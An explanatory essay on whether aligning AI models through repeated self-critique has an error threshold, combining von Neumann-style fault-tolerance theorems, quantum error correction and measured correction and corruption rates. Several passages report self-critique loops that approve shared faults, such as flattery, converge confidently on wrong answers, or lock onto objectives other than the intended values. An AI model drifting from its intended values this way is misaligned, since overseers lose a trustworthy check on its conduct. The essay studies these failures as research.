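# Does Alignment by Repeated Self-Critique Have an Error Threshold?

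## What a self-critique loop is and what an error threshold would mean

In a self-critique loop, an AI system, or a close copy of it, repeatedly judges the system's output and changes something in response. Each pass of judging and changing is a round. Most such loops run on large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to produce new text. Developers use the loops to remove mistakes from answers and computer code. They also use them for alignment, which means getting an AI system to aim at what its designers or overseers want (its intended values), because human correction is expensive and slow.

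An error threshold is the level of error above which repeated attempts at repair make a system worse. John von Neumann showed in the 1950s, for example, that a machine made of unreliable parts can compute reliably if each part fails rarely enough. The hope for AI is that a nearly aligned model would detect and remove most of its own faults, that the improved model would detect more of them, and that after enough rounds little would remain to fix. The fear is that a slightly less aligned model would accept its own faults and multiply them. The question is whether self-critique has such a threshold and, if so, whether it applies to the errors present at the start or to those that each round adds.

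### Revising answers, retraining models, building successors

A revision loop changes an answer without changing the model. Suppose a user asks for a program that counts the days between two dates. The model writes a draft. When told to criticise the draft, the same model notes that it ignores leap years, and in a further call it rewrites the program. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, trace this cycle to two methods from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, divide the work among a language model, a critic and a refiner. In a self-critique loop, one model can fill all three roles. Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, includes such a cycle, in which the critic judges drafts against a list of written principles.

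A retraining loop changes the model itself. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, a model writes several responses to a request, scores them, and is then trained towards the higher-scoring ones. The new model writes and scores the next batch. A bad score therefore affects the model's later responses and scores, whereas a bad revision made without retraining affects only the conversation in which it occurs.

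In a successor loop, each model helps to build, train or oversee the next. AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent, found faster routines for matrix multiplication, the arithmetic at the core of AI training, and Google applied AlphaEvolve's discoveries to its own AI infrastructure. An automatic evaluator scored every candidate program, so the scores did not depend on AlphaEvolve's own judgment. No such automatic check is available when an older model has to grade a newer one for honesty. Iterated amplification, a proposal for using each AI system to help people oversee a stronger one, depends on such judgments.

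The question has become pressing because of successor loops. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Both estimates concern technical work, much of it with clear answers, and neither measures how well a model judges values. But a model that does a large share of the work on its successor has many chances to pass on its faults, and people have less time to notice them.

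### What counts as an error when the target is a set of values

Pan and colleagues list toxic, biased and harmful content alongside invented facts, faulty reasoning and broken code as things that a correction loop might fix. In arithmetic an error is a wrong number, but errors in values are harder to define. Chen and colleagues point out that "better" always means better according to some evaluator, and for values there is no evaluator that everyone accepts. For example, careful people will disagree about whether a model should answer, decline or ask a question back when a teenager requests a strict diet. This matters for any threshold because a statement such as "5% of this model's outputs are wrong" has a meaning only once someone has fixed a rule for counting errors, and for values that rule is much of what people dispute. Starting error can instead be defined as the distance between the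 model's aims and the intended ones before the first round. That is closer to what people worry about, but harder to measure.

The critic may also share the fault. A model that has learned to treat flattery as kindness will write flattering answers and then approve them. Errors that the checker and the checked tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and they can do far more harm than the same number of unrelated errors. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) demonstrates this in majority-vote training, in which a model answers each question many times and training treats its most common answer as correct. Falsifying up to 30% of the true answer labels at random left the direction of the training update intact, but falsifying the same share by one shared rule destroyed it. A threshold given as a single percentage is therefore incomplete, because a 30% error rate may be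 nearly harmless or ruinous depending on whether the errors have a common pattern. The finding covers only the direction of individual updates; over a whole training run, true labels still gave the better result.

Errors also differ in severity. If a model is needlessly evasive in 400 of 10,000 conversations, a round of critique might fix 300 of these cases but introduce one new failure, in which the model helps a user plan a poisoning. The error rate would fall from 4% to about 1%, yet almost any overseer would say the model had become worse. The formulas below give every error the same weight, so they can't capture this change unless someone first assigns weights by severity.

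### The error before a round and the error after it

Suppose that some rule sorts outputs into right and wrong. Two numbers then describe a round. The error correction rate (ECR) is the chance that the round turns a wrong answer into a right one. The error introduction rate (EIR) is the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Other papers use the terms "correction" and "corruption", or "recovery" and "harm", as in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026).

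Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, measured both rates on 500 arithmetic problems. Llama 3.2 solved each problem once alone and once after reading a worked solution by another model, Mistral. On the second attempt, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers, an ECR of about 40%, and changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, an EIR of about 27%. Its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Reitich reversed the roles and gave Llama's solutions to Mistral, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The rates depend on the particular combination of model, task and prompt, so they can't be treated as fixed properties of a model.

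If *e* is the share of errors before a round, the share afterwards consists of the wrong answers that the round failed to repair and the right answers that it spoiled:

error after = *e* × (1 − ECR) + (1 − *e*) × EIR

A graph of this relationship has the error before a round on the horizontal axis, the error after it on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. A round reduces the error where the curve is below the diagonal and increases it where the curve is above. The curve meets the diagonal at fixed points, which are states that another round leaves unchanged. A fixed point is stable if nearby states move towards it. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop ends there.

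The table gives some points on the curve for three invented loops. In the steady loop, ECR is always 40% and EIR is always 10%. In the two voting loops, each new answer to a yes-or-no question is the majority vote of three independent answers from the previous round. Careless editing then makes a fixed share of the right answers wrong, 5% in one loop and 12% in the other.

| Error before the round | After: steady loop | After: voting, 5% spoiled | After: voting, 12% spoiled |
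|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 7.7% | 14.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 14.9% | 21.2% |
| 30% | 25% | 25.5% | 31.0% |
| 40% | 30% | 38.4% | 43.0% |
| 50% | 35% | 52.5% | 56.0% |
| 60% | 40% | 66.6% | 69.0% |

A round breaks even when it repairs as many errors as it introduces. In the steady loop this happens at 20% error. Out of 100 answers, the round repairs 8 of the 20 wrong ones and spoils 8 of the 80 right ones. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, recommend another round only if the share of wrong answers it repairs (ECR) divided by the share of right answers it spoils (EIR) exceeds accuracy divided by one minus accuracy. The required ratio rises steeply with accuracy. Reitich calculates that ECR must be 3 times EIR at 75% accuracy and 19 times EIR at 95%.

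The steady loop improves a model with 60% errors and damages a model with 10%, so the 20% mark works in the opposite way to an error threshold in von Neumann's sense. The loop's curve is a straight line that meets the diagonal only at this mark, which is a stable fixed point. Every starting state converges to it, so the starting error rate makes no difference in the long run.

A **starting-error threshold** is a level of starting error below which a loop improves and above which it gets worse. The voting loop with 5% spoilage has one at about 44%. If the error starts at 40%, it falls to about 7% after ten rounds, approaching a stable fixed point near 6%. If it starts at 50%, it passes 99% after eight rounds. The 44% threshold is an unstable fixed point that separates the two basins.

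Unlike in the steady loop, the chance of repair here depends on how much is already wrong. Taking the majority of three answers tends to remove errors when most answers are right and add them when most are wrong, which bends the line into an S. A starting-error threshold needs a bend of this kind. Self-critique might produce one, since a model with sounder values should also be a sounder critic, but that has to be shown for each loop. The example also assumes that the three answers are independent. If all three come from one model with one fixed misconception, they amount to a single vote, so the majority repairs nothing and careless editing makes the result worse from every starting point.

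**Per-round noise threshold.** This is a limit on the errors that each round adds, beyond which no starting point is good enough. With 12% spoilage every entry in the last column of the table is higher than the error before the round, and a model that begins with no errors at all still drifts towards 100%. The exact limit for the voting loop takes a few lines of algebra. A majority of three is wrong with probability 3*e*² − 2*e*³. Write *s* for the spoiled share, set the error after the round equal to the error before it, and divide out the solution *e* = 1. What remains is

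(1 − *s*)(1 + *e* − 2*e*²) = 1

The second bracket never exceeds 9/8, which it reaches at *e* = 25%, so the equation has no solution if *s* is greater than 1/9, about 11%. As spoilage rises to that limit, the good fixed point and the unstable one move towards each other and meet at 25% error. Above the limit both vanish, and a developer would gain nothing by starting from a better model and could only help by reducing the spoilage in each round.

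### Converging, and converging to the right thing

A loop converges if its rounds change the system less and less until it settles. A loop can converge on wrong answers, but observers can easily mistake convergence for success because answers that stop changing look like answers that have survived scrutiny. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on its own majority votes on problems from AIME 2025, a hard American mathematics contest. As training went on, the share of its answers that agreed with its most common answer rose almost to 100%, while its accuracy fell to zero.

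*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this happens. Once a wrong answer wins the vote, training rewards the attempts that agree with it and gives nothing to the attempts that were right. The wrong answer then becomes more frequent and wins the next vote by a larger margin. The contest was far too hard for the Qwen model, and nearly all its majority answers were wrong from the beginning. This is an extreme case, but it shows what would happen to a model that started with an error rate above the threshold.

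Convergence need not depend on the starting point in this way. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer the same questions over several rounds and varied the initial accuracy. The final accuracy was the same each time, as in the steady loop. Whether a loop settles, where it settles, and whether that depends on its starting point are therefore separate questions, and a good answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

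When a loop trains values, it can fail in a worse way than settling on too many errors. It may reach zero errors by its critic's count while the critic rewards something other than the intended values. Chen and colleagues call a related failure "frame lock-in": a loop can be stable, honest and well grounded in data, and still pursue an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. The loop's own measurements will not reveal this. Detecting it takes an outside reference, a source of correction that does not depend on the model being corrected, such as a test run, a proof checker or a human label. The contest problems came with an answer key, so the experimenters knew that the Qwen model had failed. For most questions of value, the closest equivalent is human judgment, and developers turned to self-critique to use less of it.

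## Theorems on reliable machines built from unreliable parts

Since human judgment is scarce, it matters how far a system can get by correcting itself with parts that are no better than the rest of it. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, studied this problem for computing machines. Zlokapa (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, distinguishes it from ordinary error correction, in which the parts that do the correcting never fail. In von Neumann's machines, the parts that correct errors by majority vote fail as often as the other parts, so his theorem is the closest classical model of a critic that shares the failings of what it criticises.

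### A memory that decays to a coin flip

One of von Neumann's first examples is a unit that stores a single yes or no by sending its own signal back to itself in every cycle. Each cycle carries a small probability *e* of a fault, which turns the signal into its opposite. If the signal is right with probability *r*, then one cycle later it is right with probability

*r*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *r*)*e*

The second term accounts for wrong signals that flip back. Each cycle multiplies the distance from 50% by 1 − 2*e*. At a fault rate of 1%, a signal that is certain to be right at the start has a 91% chance of being right after 10 cycles, 68% after 50 and 57% after 100. A lower fault rate delays this loss but doesn't prevent it. In the terms of the previous section, ECR and EIR both equal *e*, so the unit is another steady loop, with a single fixed point at 50%. At that point the signal carries no information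 about the original input, which is why von Neumann called such results irrelevant rather than incorrect.

A chain of AI models would be in a similar position if each model took its values from its predecessor and nobody compared those values with anything else.

### Three copies and a faulty vote

The remedy is redundancy. A designer builds three copies of a machine, gives them the same input and sends their outputs to a voter, which returns the answer that at least two of them share. Let *h* be the chance that any one copy is wrong, and *e* the chance that the voter fails and returns the opposite of the majority. (In the previous section *e* stood for the share of errors before a round. In this one that share is *h*.) If the copies fail independently, the majority is wrong with probability 3*h*² − 2*h*³, as in the earlier voting loop. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the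 voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter fails. Adding the two cases gives

new error = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*h*² − 2*h*³)

If *e* = 0.08 and the copies are wrong 40% of the time, the last bracket is 0.480 − 0.128 = 0.352. Multiplying by 0.84 and adding 0.08 gives 0.376, so one vote lowers the error from 40% to 37.6%. If the copies are instead wrong 60% of the time, the bracket is 1.080 − 0.432 = 0.648, and the vote raises the error to 62.4%. For another round, the designer feeds the outputs of three separate votes into a new voter.

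| Rounds of voting | *e* = 8%, start at 40% | *e* = 8%, start at 60% | *e* = 20%, start at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6% | 62.4% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 34.7% | 65.3% | 26.2% |
| 4 | 27.5% | 72.5% | 33.1% |
| 6 | 19.8% | 80.2% | 37.2% |
| 8 | 14.2% | 85.8% | 40.1% |
| 10 | 11.7% | 88.3% | 42.1% |
| Limit | 10.7% | 89.3% | 50.0% |

To find the limits, set the new error equal to *h*. One solution is *h* = 1/2. Dividing it out leaves a quadratic equation with the solutions

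*h* = ½ (1 ± √((1 − 6*e*) / (1 − 2*e*)))

For *e* = 0.08, the square root is 0.787, which gives fixed points at 0.107 and 0.893. Both are stable, and the unstable fixed point at 1/2 separates their basins of attraction.

The result therefore contains both kinds of threshold. The per-round noise threshold is *e* = 1/6. Above it, the expression under the root is negative, the two outer fixed points vanish, and every starting state drifts to 50%, as in the last column. The threshold is 1/6 because a majority of three multiplies a small distance from 50% by 1.5, the faulty voter multiplies it by 1 − 2*e*, and the product exceeds 1 only if *e* is below 1/6. The starting-error threshold is 50%. Even with good voters, the process settles on the wrong answer if the copies are wrong more than half the time at the start.

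It settles there just as firmly. At 10.7% error and at 89.3% error alike, three independent copies agree unanimously about 71% of the time.

These numbers depend on the faults being symmetric, meaning that von Neumann's voter is as likely to turn a wrong majority into a right answer as a right majority into a wrong one. In the previous section's voting loop, careless editing only spoiled right answers. This lowered the noise limit from 1/6 to 1/9 and, at 5% spoilage, moved the starting threshold from 50% to 44%. Few critics err symmetrically, so a developer could not apply 1/6 or 1/2 directly.

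The scheme also needs three times as many copies with each round, because every voter needs three inputs with separate histories. Ten rounds take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 copies of the original machine. A model that rereads its own draft ten times does something quite different, because all ten passes share one history.

### From remembering to computing

Voting preserves a result, but a computer must also combine different signals, which may disagree even when all of them are right. If the correct inputs to a majority vote are two yeses and a no, an error that turns one yes into a no changes the outcome. For such a step, von Neumann could guarantee only that the chance of a wrong output is at most *e* + 3*h*, where *e* is the chance that the component itself fails and *h* is the chance that any given input is wrong. This bound is always more than *h*.

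His construction therefore follows each vote with a computing step and each computing step with a vote. The cycle keeps the error under control if the vote removes at least as much as the computing step may add:

*e* + 3[*e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*h*² − 2*h*³)] ≤ *h*

With *e* = 0.41% and *h* = 2%, the vote cuts the error to 0.53% and the computing step then raises it to at most 1.99%, which is still below the initial 2%. With *e* = 1%, the guaranteed ceiling rises from 2% to 4.3%, then 5.6%, then 6.7%, and continues to rise. The largest *e* for which some error level satisfies the condition is 0.73%. This limit is more than twenty times stricter than 1/6 because it applies to a machine that computes with its signals, while the 1/6 limit applies to one that only stores them. Von Neumann did not consider the 0.73% limit absolute, since extra votes at each step would relax it.

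The number of parts this method needed bothered von Neumann more. Each further step in the longest chain of operations triples the number of parts, so a chain of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ of them, more than his figure for the electrons in the universe. He then proposed multiplexing, which needs fewer parts and replaces every wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and as "no" if at most 7% are, and anything in between is a malfunction. After each computing stage, a restoring stage pushes the bundle back towards all on or all off. This design requires parts that fail less than 1.07% of the time. At a fault rate of 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires fails in about 3% of operations, a bundle of 5,000 in a few per million, and a bundle of 10,000 in a few per ten billion. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have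 needed bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors.

The restoring stage has a weakness directly relevant to self-critique. It splits each wire into several, and if wires with a common origin met again at the same gate, they would fail together and the vote would be worthless. Von Neumann prevented this by randomly shuffling the wires in between. He warned that in a machine with feedback and no shuffle, "the machine remembers its mistakes, so to speak, and thereafter perpetuates them." A model that trains on its own verdicts has this feedback. Developers would have to add an equivalent of the shuffle, and it is not obvious what that would be when every verdict comes from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

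### Why one-sixth is exact

Von Neumann showed that majority voting fails at a fault rate of 1/6. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that no formula built from three-input gates can tolerate a higher rate. A formula is a circuit in which each gate passes its output to only one other gate.

Hajek and Weller's proof follows a single input bit through the circuit. Any signal that depends on the bit has one error probability when the bit is 0 and another when it is 1, and the pair can be plotted as a point in a square. On one diagonal of the square, the signal carries no information about the bit. Hajek and Weller drew a band around that diagonal and showed that, if *e* is at least 1/6, a gate whose inputs lie in the band has an output in a narrower band. The output varies linearly with each input, so they only needed to check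 the corners of the band, and only gates that compare the number of 1s with a cutoff can be extreme. Of these, the majority gate preserves the bit best, but even its output lies in a narrower band.

The last step is to show that some bit must pass through many layers. In a formula with three-input gates, the last *L* − 1 layers can take in at most 3^(*L* − 1) variables. If a function depends on more variables than that, at least one must pass through *L* layers of faulty gates, and the chance of a wrong output approaches one half as *L* grows.

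In the other direction, Hajek and Weller built a reliable formula for every fault rate below 1/6, with enough layers of voting before each computing gate. Von Neumann's own suggestion of repeated votes reaches only 9.47%. Hajek and Weller's construction needs every gate to fail with exactly the stated probability. If some gates may fail less often, the true limit lies between 8.4% and 16.7%. The proof relies on errors staying near a known level, so even better gates could do harm. No one knows a critic's fault rate that precisely, so even in an ideal case 8.4% would be the safer guide.

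Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the result to gates with any odd number of inputs *k*. Reliable formulas exist if and only if the fault rate is below

1/2 − 2^(*k* − 2) / (*k* × C)

where C is the number of ways to choose (*k* − 1)/2 things from *k* − 1. Three inputs give 1/6 again, five give 23.3%, seven give 27.1% and 101 give about 44%. The limit approaches 50% as *k* grows, so a large enough vote can make up for very poor voters. For circuits whose gates share outputs, the exact limit was still open. Evans and Schulman had earlier shown that reliable computation is impossible from 1/2 − 1/(2√*k*) upwards, which is 21.1% for three inputs.

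In a self-critique loop, the information that has to survive is the intended values. The long path in the proof suggests checking how many faulty steps lie between the source of those values and the critic's verdict. If the critic rereads the original human statement of the values in every round, the path stays short. It may misread the statement each time, but the errors need not build on each other. If each model in a successor loop learns its values only from the model before it, the path grows by one faulty step per generation. Models and values are only loosely analogous to gates and bits, but the analogy gives a reason to expect more trouble from successor loops than from repeated revision of one answer.

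### Quantum computers and the floor under their errors

The best physical evidence for error thresholds now comes from quantum computers, whose basic units, qubits, are far less reliable than transistors. The quantum threshold theorem holds that a computation of any length can succeed if each component fails with a probability below some fixed value. IBM's *Threshold theorem*, a lesson for students, explains the proof with nested codes. A small code spreads one qubit of information over seven physical qubits and can repair any single fault among them. Two faults must coincide to cause a failure, so if each component fails with probability *p*, the encoded computation fails at each step with a probability of at most C*p*², where C now depends on the code and the circuitry around it. This is an improvement if *p* is below 1/C. The designer then treats each encoded qubit as a component and encodes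 it again. After *k* levels the failure probability is at most

(C*p*)^(2^*k* − 1) × *p*

Suppose C is 100, so the threshold is 1%. With *p* = 0.1%, one level reduces the failure probability to 1 in 10,000, two levels to 1 in a million and three to 1 in 10 billion. Each level multiplies the number of qubits by only seven, not counting helper qubits. With *p* = 2%, the bound rises with each level, to 4%, 16% and then more than 100%. For the surface code, a more practical design, IBM gives a threshold of roughly 0.1% to 1%.

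*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reported the first memories that clearly met the condition. The size of such a code is measured by its distance, roughly the number of faults needed to turn one stored value into another without detection. Increasing the distance by two cut the error by a factor of 2.14, and the largest memory, with 101 qubits, failed in 0.143% of correction cycles. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reported that the error fell about twelvefold per step on Quantinuum's Helios machine. The largest memory there failed about 5 times in a million cycles, which *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reported as a record low. That figure is rough because it rests on three failures in 29,000 runs, but the twelvefold trend across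 three code sizes leaves little doubt that the machine is below its threshold.

Google's experiment also showed where the exponential improvement stops. The researchers tested a simpler code, which guards against only one type of error at a time, up to distance 29. The error fell about eightfold per step at first, then levelled off near 1 in 10 billion. In five and a half hours of running time, six bursts of errors each struck a neighbourhood of about 30 qubits at once. Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, traced such bursts to radiation hitting the chip, which disturbs the qubits for about a millisecond, or a thousand correction cycles. They point out that bursts affecting a large fraction of the qubits set a floor on the error, however many qubits the code has.

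*Resilience of the surface code to error bursts* (2024) reports simulations in which the code stayed below threshold through a single burst, as long as the fault rates during and outside it were low enough. But engineers lowered the error floor by reducing the shared cause of the faults. On Google's earlier chips, bursts came about every ten seconds and kept the error near 1 in a million. Redesigned junctions in the qubits cut damaging bursts to about one an hour, and the floor dropped ten-thousandfold. Lavasani and colleagues dealt with a milder shared cause, qubits that slip out of their two working states and spread faults to others. Returning these qubits to their working states reduced the error fourfold in the smallest code and eightfold in the next larger one, so the larger code gained more from breaking the correlation.

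### What carries over to a model that critiques itself

The theorems assume that faults occur independently, that the copies should agree, that the majority is right at the start, and that the designer knows which states count as valid (the code). They also assume that the design of the correcting apparatus doesn't change. These assumptions are all harder to justify for a self-critique loop, some more than others.

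The proofs do not need full independence. Gács's work on self-repairing computers, *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (1986), requires only that the probability of faults at all of *n* given places be at most *p* to the power *n*. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having picked up some misconception in training. Under Gács's condition, the probability that ten copies all have it should be at most about one in ten trillion. But the probability is 5%, because the copies are the same model. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which applies a voting scheme to model calls, justifies assuming independence on the grounds that the calls use different random seeds and sampling temperatures. These change the random part of an answer but not what the model has learned.

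Without independence, von Neumann's guarantee weakens to an error of at most *e* + 3*h*, even for a simple vote, where *e* is the voter's error rate and *h* is each copy's. If copies start at 1% error and the voter fails 0.5% of the time, this upper bound rises to 3.5%, 11%, 33.5% and then past 100% with successive votes. With independent copies, the error would settle at about 0.5%. The bound describes the worst case, but errors can also accumulate in milder cases. If three copies always fail together, the new error is *h* + *e*(1 − 2*h*), and the machine decays exactly like the memory unit. Voting can also raise the error rate when the voter is flawless. If, out of 100 questions, copies A and B both fail on five, A and C on another five, and B and C on five more, each copy is wrong on 10 questions but the majority is wrong on 15.

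Adding voters does not fix this. The variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that if the correctness of any two answers has a correlation of 0.2, the average of an unlimited number of answers varies as much as the average of five independent ones.

A critic may be even less independent of the author than their shared knowledge implies. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when the same errors appear to be someone else's. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), this blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, and adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. So part of the dependence comes from how the loop presents the text, and a developer can remove that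 part with little effort. But a prompt can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, and that shared ignorance is the part that resembles the radiation burst.

Von Neumann's construction relies on copies that should agree, and a typical revision loop has none. It has one draft, one critique and one revision, and the critique is not a second attempt at the answer. For a sum, a developer could sample many attempts and take the most common answer. When a grieving user asks for advice, however, good answers differ, and there is no particular reason to think the most common one is right. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) extends the construction to signals with more than two values, but the copies still carry a single intended value. Unlike a majority vote, a critic can follow an argument line by line or test a claim against the user's question, so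 it may find a fault that every draft contains. The theorems don't cover this ability, so they neither guarantee that self-critique works nor rule it out.

The requirement that the majority starts right applies to each question separately, which makes it stricter than it looks. In the table below, each of three invented models is wrong 20% of the time on average, and a flawless voter takes the majority answer from independent attempts at each question.

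| How the errors are spread | One answer | Majority of three | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every question | 20% | 10.4% | 0% |
| 65% on a quarter of the questions, 5% on the rest | 20% | 18.5% | 25% |
| 100% on a fifth of the questions, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, a little voting helps but a lot hurts, because with enough votes the majority settles on the wrong answer to questions the model usually gets wrong. For the Qwen model that trained itself to zero accuracy on contest problems, nearly all the questions were of this kind. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) likewise derives a floor on the error of majority voting from the failures that samples share. An average error rate below 50% therefore doesn't guarantee that more voting will help, and for values the troubling cases are those where a model is consistently and confidently wrong.

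A quantum computer can find faults without knowing the right answer because its designers have fixed in advance which relations between qubits hold in a valid state, and the machine checks only those relations. If enough faults line up to turn one valid state into another, every check passes and the error goes undetected. Nobody has a list of valid states for values. A critic can check whether a model's judgments are consistent with one another or with a written text, but a coherent set of bad values would also pass, much as the wrong valid state does.

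Von Neumann let his gates fail but, as Gács points out, he had to assume that the intricate wiring between them was immune to errors. When the organisation that corrects errors exists only in software, errors can disable it too. Gács shows why simple remedies fall short. If each cell in a row adopts the majority state among itself and its two neighbours, two adjacent wrong cells stay wrong, because together they outnumber the one correct neighbour each has. Gács did construct a row of cells that keeps repairing its own organisation, so the problem is solvable in principle, but the construction is elaborate and the designer specifies the correct organisation beforehand.

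In a retraining loop, each round changes the critic as well, so the critic's fault rate can rise from round to round. Von Neumann's recursion uses a constant fault rate, *e*, which he called unrealistic even for vacuum tubes and neurons. A loop that only revises answers avoids this problem because the critic stays the same.

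## Mathematical models of repeated self-correction

The simplest model is the steady loop described earlier, in which each answer is either right or wrong and the repair rate (ECR) and spoiling rate (EIR) are fixed. If the critic, the prompt and the mix of questions stay the same, measuring these two rates is enough to forecast a whole revision loop.

### Two rates and one end point

In terms of accuracy (Acc), the share of right answers, the earlier formula for the error after a round becomes

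new Acc = Acc × (1 − EIR) + (1 − Acc) × ECR

Accuracy stops changing when the round spoils as many answers as it repairs, so that Acc × EIR = (1 − Acc) × ECR. Solving for Acc gives ECR / (ECR + EIR), which Yang and colleagues call Upp, for "upper bound". Subtracting Upp from both sides of the first equation shows that every round multiplies the distance to Upp by the same factor, α = 1 − ECR − EIR. After *t* rounds, therefore,

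Accₜ = Upp − αᵗ × (Upp − Acc₀)

where Acc₀ is the accuracy before the first round. Yang and colleagues write "critique score" for ECR and "confidence level" for 1 − EIR, the chance that the model keeps a right answer. They found α to be between 0 and 1, which means that accuracy approaches Upp from one side, and faster if α is small. The name "upper bound" fits only loops that start below it. A loop that starts above Upp sinks to it.

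Suppose ECR is 30% and EIR is 5%. Then Upp is 0.30/0.35, or 85.7%, and α is 0.65.

| Rounds | Accuracy, starting at 70% | Accuracy, starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 91.8% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 81.4% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 86.8% |
| 10 | 85.5% | 85.8% |
| Limit | 85.7% | 85.7% |

Out of 1,000 answers from the weaker model, the first round corrects 90 of the 300 wrong ones and spoils 35 of the 700 right ones. For the stronger model, it corrects 15 of 50 and spoils about 48 of 950. This mathematical model has no starting-error threshold, because accuracy approaches 85.7% over repeated rounds wherever it starts. A system that starts above that level gets worse, so a developer who expected the loop to remove the last faults from a nearly aligned system would see it add more than it removed.

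To test the formula, Yang and colleagues measured Acc₀, ECR and EIR in a single round, drew the predicted curve, and compared it with five actual rounds. They ran only some of the 64 possible combinations of eight models and eight datasets. They judged the match to be close by looking at the plotted curves. For one model, Llama-3-8B, they also checked that ECR and EIR stayed nearly constant from round to round.

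They varied the initial accuracy from 0% to 100% and found that it made no difference to the final accuracy, but this result is due in large part to the design of the experiment. The model saw only the question and its latest answer. In a process of this kind, the starting point eventually stops affecting the result, provided there is some chance of getting from any answer to any other. The experiment is therefore good evidence about revision with a fixed model, but little evidence about loops in which each round changes the model.

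### When another round pays

A round gains (1 − Acc) × ECR and loses Acc × EIR. It helps only if the gain is larger, and dividing both sides by EIR × (1 − Acc) turns this into the break-even condition of Liu and Meng:

ECR / EIR > Acc / (1 − Acc)

This is the same as requiring Acc to be below Upp. In the example above, ECR/EIR is 6, which is enough for the weaker model, which needs 2.3, but not for the stronger one, which needs 19. Reitich, who derived the condition independently, points out that at 95% accuracy no ECR can satisfy it if EIR is above 1/19, or about 5.3%, because ECR can't exceed 100%.

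The break-even accuracy varies widely. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, measured repair and damage rates that imply a break-even accuracy of 95.4% in a favourable setting and 28.9% in a deliberately difficult one. A model with 70% accuracy should keep revising in the first setting and stop immediately in the second.

Liu and Meng tested seven models on two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH) and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. An EIR of about 0.5% separated the models that self-correction helped or left alone from those it harmed. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points in accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini did not change. The other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy.

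The 0.5% boundary depends on a model's accuracy and ECR. According to the break-even condition, the highest tolerable EIR is ECR × (1 − Acc) / Acc. With an ECR of 10%, that is 0.53% for a model with 95% accuracy and 4.3% for one with 70%. A boundary near zero is therefore expected for accurate models that seldom correct their remaining mistakes. The limit also falls as accuracy rises. Even with an ECR of 30%, it is only 0.3% at 99% accuracy and 0.03% at 99.9%.

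Liu and Meng also changed the EIR directly. A prompt that made GPT-4o-mini verify its answer first reduced its EIR from 2% to 0% and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. An EIR of 2% can lower accuracy by at most two points per round, so the loss must have built up over several rounds. The prompt made almost no difference to models whose EIR was already below the boundary. Changing the EIR directly gives better evidence than comparing models, which differ in many other ways. But the gain was tiny. The prompt stopped the damage without making the model much better at fixing errors, which Liu and Meng think probably takes further training. They also tried using the model's stated confidence to decide when to stop. This halted the harmful revisions, but asking for the confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

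A stricter check usually also has a drawback. In experiments reported in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a model judged its own answer several times and revised it if any, most or all of the judgments were negative, depending on the rule being tested. Changing the rule reduced missed errors only by increasing false alarms, or the reverse. Under all three rules, the loop made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

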